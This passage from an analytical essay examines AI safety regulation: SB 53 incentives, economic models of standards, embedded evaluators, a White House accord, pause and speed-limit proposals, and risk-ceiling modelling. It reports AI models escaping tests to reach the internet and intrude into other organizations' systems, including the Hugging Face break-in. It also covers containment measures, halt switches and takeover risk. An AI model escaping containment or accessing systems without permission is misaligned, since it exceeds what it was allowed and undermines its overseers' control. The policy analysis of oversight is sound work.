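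These small fines are better suited to enforcing paperwork. If an incident report takes $50,000 of staff time, a possible fine of $1 million makes filing worthwhile once the chance of paying the fine exceeds 5 percent. But if the report could lead to a lawsuit costing $100 million, the firm has far more to gain from silence.

A standard that only requires safety work would still let a careful developer release a model that is too dangerous. To prevent this, the standard would have to forbid releasing any model above a certain level of risk, which would make it a direct restriction. Under SB 53, developers describe their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they will do when a model reaches them.

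### What else gives these laws force

Publishing safety frameworks lets outsiders look for breaches. In February 2026, within days of OpenAI releasing a coding model, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of violating SB 53 by releasing it without safeguards that OpenAI's published framework seemed to require for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

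The dispute also shows a weakness in letting firms write their own standards. Breaking a precise promise is easier to prove, so lawyers will tend to prefer vague wording. Developers can also withdraw promises. According to the policy tracker PolicyRisk, a large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a short reason for the change. The law bars it from making false statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

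Employees can reveal what the public documents leave out. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), from the legal site Regulatory Oversight, notes that whistleblowers who sue under the act can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees. An employee who lost a valuable stake in the company would need other California laws to recover that money. If someone does speak up, the financial consequences for the company could be much larger than the state's fine. So could the loss of goodwill that the law firm Steptoe warns of in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

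A framework can also become evidence in a lawsuit, because victims can use it to help prove negligence if the developer skipped a precaution it had publicly promised. In the running example, a careless launch causes $10 billion in expected harm, so each percentage point added to the chance that victims sue and win adds $100 million to the developer's expected costs, a hundred times SB 53's maximum fine.

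California exempts incident reports, and developers' assessments of the risks of using models internally, from its public records law, according to the news site CalMatters. Confidentiality makes firms more willing to report to the state, but it will make the incident reports less useful to victims and deprives customers and investors of information they could use to pressure firms.

The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market, which is a stronger power than the fine. If a fifth of the developer's $10 billion came from Europe, losing that market would cost it $2 billion, as much as it saves by skipping the work. The threat is greater if it covers later models. Its strength depends on how much business the developer does in Europe and whether the Commission would be willing to withdraw a product that millions of Europeans use.

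### How a weak standard can lower safety

Even a perfectly enforced standard can do harm if it applies to the wrong firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a market in which a developer makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

The government moves first by announcing a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. The two firms then agree how to split the revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist may add more safety but cannot remove any. They then sell the product, and revenue rises with its final safety. Each firm pays for the safety it adds, at a cost that grows with the square of the amount. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

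Let *g* be the safety level the developer reaches, *f* the final level and *d* the developer's share of revenue. In the simplest version, the developer earns *df* − *g*² and the specialist earns (1 − *d*)*f* − (*f* − *g*)². If the firms split the revenue equally and the government sets no minimum, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. Adding more would cost either firm more than its half of the extra revenue.

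Suppose the government now requires the specialist to reach 0.49 but sets no minimum for the developer. The firms were already above that level, but the rule lowers final safety to 0.49 because the developer stops investing and leaves all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist complies because its half of the revenue, 0.245, just covers its cost of 0.24. The developer also receives 0.245 and has no costs, so its profit rises from about 0.188 to 0.245.

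| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

By the paper's definition, regulation backfires when some minimum above zero leads to a lower final safety level than no regulation would. The authors proved that in every game of this form, some minimum for the specialist, slightly below the level the firms would have reached without regulation, makes the product less safe. This is true however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The proof assumes costs that rise with the square of the effort, though the authors expect the result to hold for steeper costs too.

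Safety can fall further than in the example. With an equal split of revenue, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and one near the bottom of that range cuts safety by almost a quarter. If the developer receives only a fifth of the revenue, the range narrows to 0.45–0.5, because the developer contributes less to safety even without a minimum. A minimum above 0.5 cannot backfire, since the specialist must exceed the old safety level or leave the market.

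The table's last row shows the paper's more encouraging result. When both firms face a suitable minimum safety standard, safety doubles and both earn more. A promise alone would not achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would profit by doing less than it had agreed. A legal minimum lets the other firm rely on that promise, which may be one reason firms sometimes ask for regulation.

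The model shows the risk of putting a standard in the wrong place, but it omits much of the case for having one. Safety matters in the model only because customers pay for it, so harm to bystanders is left out. The model also has only one developer, and everyone follows the rules. SB 53 avoids that problem of placement by putting its duties on developers. The result counts more against the common proposal to regulate only the uses of AI and leave general-purpose models alone, which critics of SB 1047 such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng favored.

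Exemptions can distort decisions as well. The EU exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how a developer responds to a fixed penalty for being less open than a legal threshold. The developer compares the penalty with the revenue it would lose by opening its model. As models improve, developers generally prefer to keep them closed because they can earn more from subscriptions, so the same penalty can change how a weak model is released but have no effect on a strong one.

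### Customers who pay for safety

A developer may invest in safety even when no standard requires it, because unsafe models are expensive for the businesses that use them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about refunds. An airline that expects such cases will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

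*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes this demand in a model with one AI provider and several competing businesses. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each business. The businesses add their own safety training, then compete for customers. Accidents cost the businesses money through lost reputation or penalties. The provider doesn't pay these costs directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

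If the provider does little, each firm continues safety training until another example would cost more than it saves. The amount of training is then (*βbA*/*λ*) raised to the power 1/(1 + *β*), where *b* measures the cost of accidents, *A* how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, *λ* the price of each training example, and *β* how quickly accidents decline with more training. If *β* is 1, the formula is a square root, so making accidents four times as costly only doubles training and halves accidents. Fines therefore have diminishing returns, even when firms always pay them.

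Competition leads businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits, because each gains from safer AI partly by taking customers from its rivals. But competition also reduces their profits, which can leave them less reason to invest at all. The provider tends to invest too little because it pays the full cost of its training and recovers only part of the benefit in fees. The businesses would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately.

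In this model, requiring the businesses to meet a minimum safety level never reduces anyone's investment. A minimum below what they would have chosen has no effect, and a higher one increases safety until it becomes so strict that they stop using AI. Laufer and colleagues found that weak standards can backfire, and Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler assumptions about costs and their treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the negotiations probably matters too. In Laufer's model, the firms split the revenue before the developer does its work, so the developer can cut back without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's, the provider negotiates afterward, and businesses pay less for a less safe AI model. Weak standards are therefore more likely to backfire where long contracts fix prices in advance.

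Audits of the provider's model also increase total safety in Tsoy's analysis, though a very strict requirement could drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents make businesses invest more but reduce their profits. Subsidies for safety training raise both investment and profits at public expense. A subsidy to the provider could correct its tendency to invest too little, and the government could recover some of the money by taxing the firms that benefit.

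These results assume perfect enforcement with sufficiently large fines, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not have. Tsoy's model also covers only lesser harms, such as toxic output and bad advice, not catastrophes. An airline will pay for a chatbot that describes refunds correctly, but it has little reason to pay more for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a biological weapon.

### What developers did before the laws

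AI companies published safety frameworks well before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. Around that deadline, Meta published its framework and xAI published a draft. SB 53 became law seven months later, so it cannot have caused the first frameworks, although the prospect of regulation may have encouraged them.

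The law has more effect on firms that are late or change their minds. When xAI published its draft safety framework, it promised a final version within three months but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its safety documentation. California's SB 53 now requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, and to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53. Its older, voluntary policy had included a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, and Anthropic dropped that promise two months later.

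Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Because the duties behind the code are mandatory, the law at least caused developers to give commitments to a regulator.

Incident reports are harder to assess. Developers have 15 days to tell California about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state's first annual summary is not due until 2027, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, so there is no public count yet of the reports filed under the law.

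The best-known disclosures of 2026 were public statements by the companies. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI reported similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). SB 53 does not require developers to publish such reports. Its definition of an incident covers a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, for example, but may not cover an intrusion that does little damage. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage (copy in Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025, *California SB 53*).

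Companies may also copy one another's safety practices. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. Those companies, he writes, almost always became more interested in the practice. Careless companies would then risk losing skilled researchers, who are scarce. But Amodei is a chief executive defending his own strategy, and he gives no figures.

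### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a developer is still training a model or using it internally. According to Apollo, the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in appeared much earlier in development, so tests of finished models could not have caught it. Apollo's business is evaluating models, and it is preparing to do so at these earlier stages, so it stands to gain from the change it recommends.

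In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Evaluators would be able to watch models during training, question staff and check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, as another evaluator. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

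No law required any of this. Evaluators raise the chance that someone discovers a breach but add no penalty for it. If they raised that chance from 5 to 90 percent, the expected SB 53 fine would grow from $50,000 to $900,000, which is still trivial beside $2 billion. Their findings will matter mainly if they can publish them or if a regulator can act on them.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report from inside the company, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on that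 evidence. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning without it.

Gyges (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluding that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify a financial auditor. The comparison with bank supervisors, which Amodei had made in proposing embedded evaluators, is weak because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

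Another problem is who pays the auditor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic would pay Accenture even though Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that the source of payment matters a great deal. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories cut their pollution.

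The Gujarat reform relied on an existing standard and a regulator that could punish violators. Anthropic has acknowledged that AI evaluators have no common standard for what they should see or how they should report it. The danger of a new model is also much harder to measure than smoke. Still, a government could randomly assign evaluators and fund them centrally without first settling how dangerous the models are.

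### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for what it describes as four layers of control, Mascellino reported. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and behavior, including unintended hacking, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members should oversee the whole system and make sure the company fixes any problems.

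The accord has no legal penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In the running example, a company that ignored it would save $2 billion and pay no fine. It would risk embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit if it had told investors or customers that it was complying. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the text leaves open turning the measures into law later, and Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. An executive order in June had already set up a federal review of advanced models before release, but that review was also voluntary (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

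Anthropic had promised to invite evaluators in earlier in September and announced the Accenture partnership 11 days before the accord was signed, so the accord did not cause that decision. It may have more influence on signatories that had made no such commitment. They have now publicly agreed to outside audits, and journalists, staff and legislators can ask them about that specific commitment.

The signatories and their allies disagreed about what should follow. David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". In November he proposed legislation that would require audits and embedded evaluators and limit how fast developers could advance.

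## Pauses, bans and speed limits on AI development

The main forms of direct restriction limit quite different things, and an inspector would have to check something different for each.

| Restriction | What it limits | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a class of system | Building or releasing any model that fits a definition | What the model can do |
| Pause | All training and improvement of the most capable models | That no chips are doing this work |
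| Compute cap | The chips or data centers a firm may use | Chips, buildings and electricity |
| Minimum compute shares | The compute left over for improving models | How the firm divides its compute |
| Lag on research models | Which models may help to build the next ones | Which model does each piece of research |
| Risk ceiling | The chance of catastrophe each month | The risk itself, as assessors estimate it |

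A cap on compute can be enforced partly because data centers are easy to find, but it also restricts harmless uses, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer questions about tax. A risk ceiling would restrict only dangerous AI, but regulators would have to estimate the danger because nobody can measure it directly.

### Bans and pauses

The best-known call for a pause is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of new technologies. It asked AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and governments to step in if the labs refused. More than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders signed it, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. None of the leading developers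 paused, and one signatory, Elon Musk, founded the AI developer xAI the same year.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their dangers, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models. Amodei had a stake in the question, since his company, Anthropic, released its first Claude model in the same month as the letter calling for a pause.

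In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed laws to protect workers, communities and the environment, as the Guardian reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. This would act as a loose compute cap. It would limit how many chips the industry could run but not how they were used, so a developer could still train a larger model by serving fewer customers.

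Six months later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill aimed at the models themselves. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, also lists a "corporate death penalty."

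These penalties are much stronger than the fines in current AI laws. A firm worth $500 billion that expected to earn $10 billion from a forbidden launch would obey if it saw more than a 2 percent chance of dissolution. But even a high chance of dissolution might not deter a developer that expected superintelligence to earn it trillions. The summary also proposes that the new agency monitor the most capable models throughout their development.

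The definition of superintelligence causes more trouble. The sponsors' summary covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably fit that description. Press accounts of the bill itself give a narrower definition, a system that exceeds human cognition or could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans. A model that can write a convincing scam email has some of that ability. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but for that to be true, the department would have to decide how capable of deception a system must be before the ban applies.

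Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar answered those who preferred voluntary commitments by saying that no other industry sets rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

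### Proposals to slow down without stopping

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. They did not specify how to do this in their letter. A few days later the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave the most detailed answer in *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposed four ideas that the group called tentative.

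The simplest restriction is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. An auditor would only have to confirm that they weren't using any chips for anything else. Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause, for example by generating training data beforehand, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

The second option would let companies resume training if they devoted minimum shares of their compute to customers and safety research. A company might have to spend 70 percent on customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent to improve its models. Safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and companies have an incentive to blur the difference. The AI Futures Project would therefore require them to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company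 that used this compute to improve its models would then pay for research that benefited its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing their newest methods if they had to publish them. The proposal therefore starts with a safety share of 5 percent, which is small enough to do little harm even if a company used all of it for capability research.

A customer firm could also create a loophole by using a developer's model to generate training data and selling that data back to the developer. To close it, the proposal would bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

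Under the third option, developers would have to wait at least nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. This would delay the point at which an untrustworthy model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The lag would matter most if AI greatly accelerates AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress toward automating AI research but are less sure how much this will speed up capabilities. If the speedup is small, developers would lose little by waiting, so the AI Futures Project hopes that skeptics will tolerate the lag.

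The fourth option is a risk ceiling. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1 percent a month. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would together have about a 42 percent chance of causing one. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. A 1 percent monthly risk is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the outcome would be much worse. The AI Futures Project calls the figure "enormously high" but thinks companies might struggle to meet even this limit while AI was improving so quickly.

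Amodei's proposals of autumn 2026 mix several of these forms. His first essay argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the research that produces the next AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Leaders of several rival developers endorsed the essay within hours, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026).

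The second essay turned the ideas into legislation that Congress could enact. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train an advanced model or use it internally. The government or licensed testers could block a release or even internal training, and developers could proceed with a model above certain capability thresholds only if safety and security had improved to match. The essay's "speed limit" is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model could help improve future models. The AI Futures Project's lag on research models works the same way but is more than three times as long.

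Anthropic adopted a shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security work can start at once. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and moved more than 100 staff to safety and security. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

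In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Under the same assumption, the waiting period Amodei wants in law would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" hoped for in the first essay. Both figures are upper limits on the delay, since research continues with the previous model during each wait.

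Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no argument for his belief that they can. In the running example, where the possible harm is $5 trillion, a delayed launch is worthwhile only if safety work cuts the chance of disaster to below 0.1 percent. Whether people prefer a speed limit or a ban will depend on whether they think that is achievable.

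### What extra time buys

Delaying AI development does not automatically make it safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished dangers that depend on how long a risky state lasts from dangers that come with each step out of it. A model in use can act against its developer's intentions on any day, so the total danger grows the longer it operates. Training a stronger model with unknown properties adds a separate danger, which depends on the size of the step rather than on how long the developer waited before taking it.

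Suppose that running today's model carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month and that building its successor adds a one-time risk of 10 percent. If the successor arrives after 12 months, the total risk is roughly 22 percent. Delaying it to 24 months raises the total to 34 percent, because the current model runs for another 12 months and building the successor is just as dangerous. If researchers use the extra year to halve the danger of building the successor, the total is 29 percent, which is still higher than without the delay.

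The result changes if today's model is fairly safe. If its risk is 0.1 percent a month, the total risk on the original schedule is about 11 percent, and waiting while researchers halve the danger of the step reduces this to about 7 percent. A slowdown is therefore most useful when current models do little harm, future models look much more dangerous, and researchers have some way to make those future models safer.

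### Gan's model of a safety deadline

Nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from AI. In the economics paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a government can promise without knowing this. The paper models the period between the arrival of AI that fully automates software engineering and the arrival of AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task.

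A developer in the model divides its compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger of every later model. Let *h* be the danger per month of running the current model, *k* the danger per unit of added capability and *v* the speed at which capability grows. If safety research has halved the danger *n* times, the hazard, or rate of catastrophe per month, is

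(*h* + *kv*) / 2ⁿ.

Both *h* and *k* can change as capability rises. A pause sets *v* to zero, which removes the danger of new steps while the pause lasts, but *h* remains. Hazards add up over time, and if the total is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ.

The main numbers come from the AI Futures Project's example. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which Gan takes to mean an irreversible loss of human control. Gan estimated how productive safety research would have to be from the project's guess that good regulation could reduce the risk to 40 percent. If a 12-month pause at the start accounts for this improvement, each month of safety research at the usual effort removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, a rate Gan calls the fitted productivity. At that rate, the six weeks by which Anthropic delayed its next model would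 remove about 11 percent of later danger.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that better models speed up research, so the second half of the rise in capability happens in the last three months. Those months contain three quarters of the total danger. A month at the final hazard level would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan then asks whether a government could promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay. The ceiling is about 5 percent a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Each level of capability must arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because 12 months represents the time before a rival could catch up.

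Without safety research, just running the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the developer's compute goes to safety. Using 20 times the normal compute makes research less than three times as fast, because returns diminish and some knowledge comes from studying models in use. The developer therefore needs at least 17.2 months and has 30, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumed, no rule can keep both promises.

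This is only a minimum, because the developer also needs compute to build the models. Gan's policy for covering both safety and model building is to learn and then replay. For 12 months the developer stops improving its models and puts all its compute into safety. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original full-speed schedule, exactly a year late, with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent still goes to safety.

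This policy works as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumed, a threshold Gan calls the policy's productivity bound. At that threshold, the danger halves about 2.8 times in the first year and another four times in the replay, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. If research is as productive as the fitted estimate, the chance is 2 percent.

Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The loss is this small only because services after month 30 are so valuable in the model. Over the first two years customers lose everything, since the developer serves nobody until month 30. A real company would then have no revenue to pay for the growing supply of chips that the replay needs, but the model assumes that compute grows anyway. If officials could be sure that research was at least as productive as the fitted estimate, a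 milder version would be enough. The developer would spend 7.5 months on safety alone and then give 39 percent of its compute to customers, who would lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years and about half over two. The risk would be 8 percent.

All these figures rest on forecasters' judgments. The 75 percent figure is an illustration from the AI Futures Project. Gan also cites another forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. The productivity thresholds don't depend on the 75 percent figure, because they stay the same when the danger and the ceiling are scaled down together. But they are sensitive to how fast safety research works, which Gan inferred from one guess about what regulation could achieve.

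### Risk ceilings and fixed shares of compute

The AI Futures Project prefers a well-run risk ceiling to minimum compute shares. A ceiling slows development only when the danger is high and, unlike fixed shares, it rewards anything else that reduces the danger. A company could satisfy it by choosing a safer but less efficient design, monitoring its models more closely or withdrawing one that misbehaved.

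A ceiling also depends heavily on the people who estimate the risk. Companies will press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder under a rule that sets the same shares for everyone. The AI Futures Project also worries that assessors who look only a month ahead will give companies little reason to fund long-term safety research.

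Gan's comparison also shows that if safety research turns out to be unproductive, a ceiling holds development back for longer, whereas fixed shares keep the schedule and let the risk rise. Gan set each rule in the table to cause 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity, then tested it with less productive research. The last column covers ten versions of the model with different assumptions about how safety research works, with each rule readjusted for each version.

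| Rule | Delay if research is half as productive | Delay if it is a quarter as productive | Change in the chance of catastrophe across ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 12 months | 12 months | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Pause with compute moved to safety | 12 months | 12 months | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Lag on research models | 12 months | 12 months | Between a 12-point rise and a 36-point fall |
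| Risk ceiling | 25 months | 52 months | Between a 24-point rise and a 74-point fall |

The ceiling has both the best and the worst result. It slows development at a late stage, when each extra month of running a model is most dangerous, so it can backfire if researchers learn little in that time. The lag has the same weakness. It had to be 21 months long to cause a year's delay, far longer than anything Amodei has proposed. When safety research achieved nothing, the lag raised the chance of catastrophe by almost 17 percentage points, compared with about 5 for compute shares. Only the rules that moved compute into safety research early reduced risk in every version.

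A monthly ceiling on risk also limits total risk only weakly. A 5 percent risk each month for 30 months allows a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than the chance at full speed. Gan's policies do better because they keep risk well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on total risk would avoid this problem, but it would be just as hard to combine with a deadline.

Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to slow down. The project would wait until late in the process, when more capable models could help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning, when it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. An immediate pause is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting is better only if half of what researchers learn from early models also stops being useful for later ones. The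 best time to start is then month 9, which gives a risk of 27 percent instead of 30.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether lessons from weak models apply to strong ones. Amodei's remark about bacteria implies that in 2023 they mostly did not. If that is still true, an early pause wastes the time it gains. Gan proposes that a government unsure whether the lessons apply should measure how well safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), whom Gan cites, took a different approach and proved that a speed limit that adapts to new evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee.

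### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work, which gives a little evidence of how a company uses a pause. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

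OpenAI described the results in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

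Eleven days were enough because OpenAI had a specific fault to fix and could tell when it had fixed it. Most of the changes make it harder for a model to escape or easier to stop one that does, but they do not make a model less likely to try. A pause to make models less likely to try would have no obvious end, because researchers have no agreed test for whether they have succeeded.

The halt also stopped evaluations, including some that measure how dangerous a model is. Stopping them made sense when a research model had just got out, but it shows that a strict pause can interrupt safety work. The pause did not cover the models OpenAI's customers were using, so any danger from those continued.

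This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't show that the company needed to stop training to make the changes. The 35-second switch may matter most for future regulation, because a government that ordered a pause would need companies to be able to carry it out quickly, and at least one has now built a way to do so.

### Catch-up, definitions and lost benefits

Critics often warn that AI development could suddenly catch up when a pause ends. Chips and research ideas keep accumulating while training is forbidden, so developers may then advance much faster than before the pause. The AI Futures Project has itself warned that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress once the agreement ended.

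In Gan's model, a developer that pauses for 12 months at the start, learns nothing about safety and then resumes with more compute lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points. The wait adds only a little danger because the first model is fairly safe, and the developer afterward spends less time at the levels where running a model is most dangerous. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk instead.

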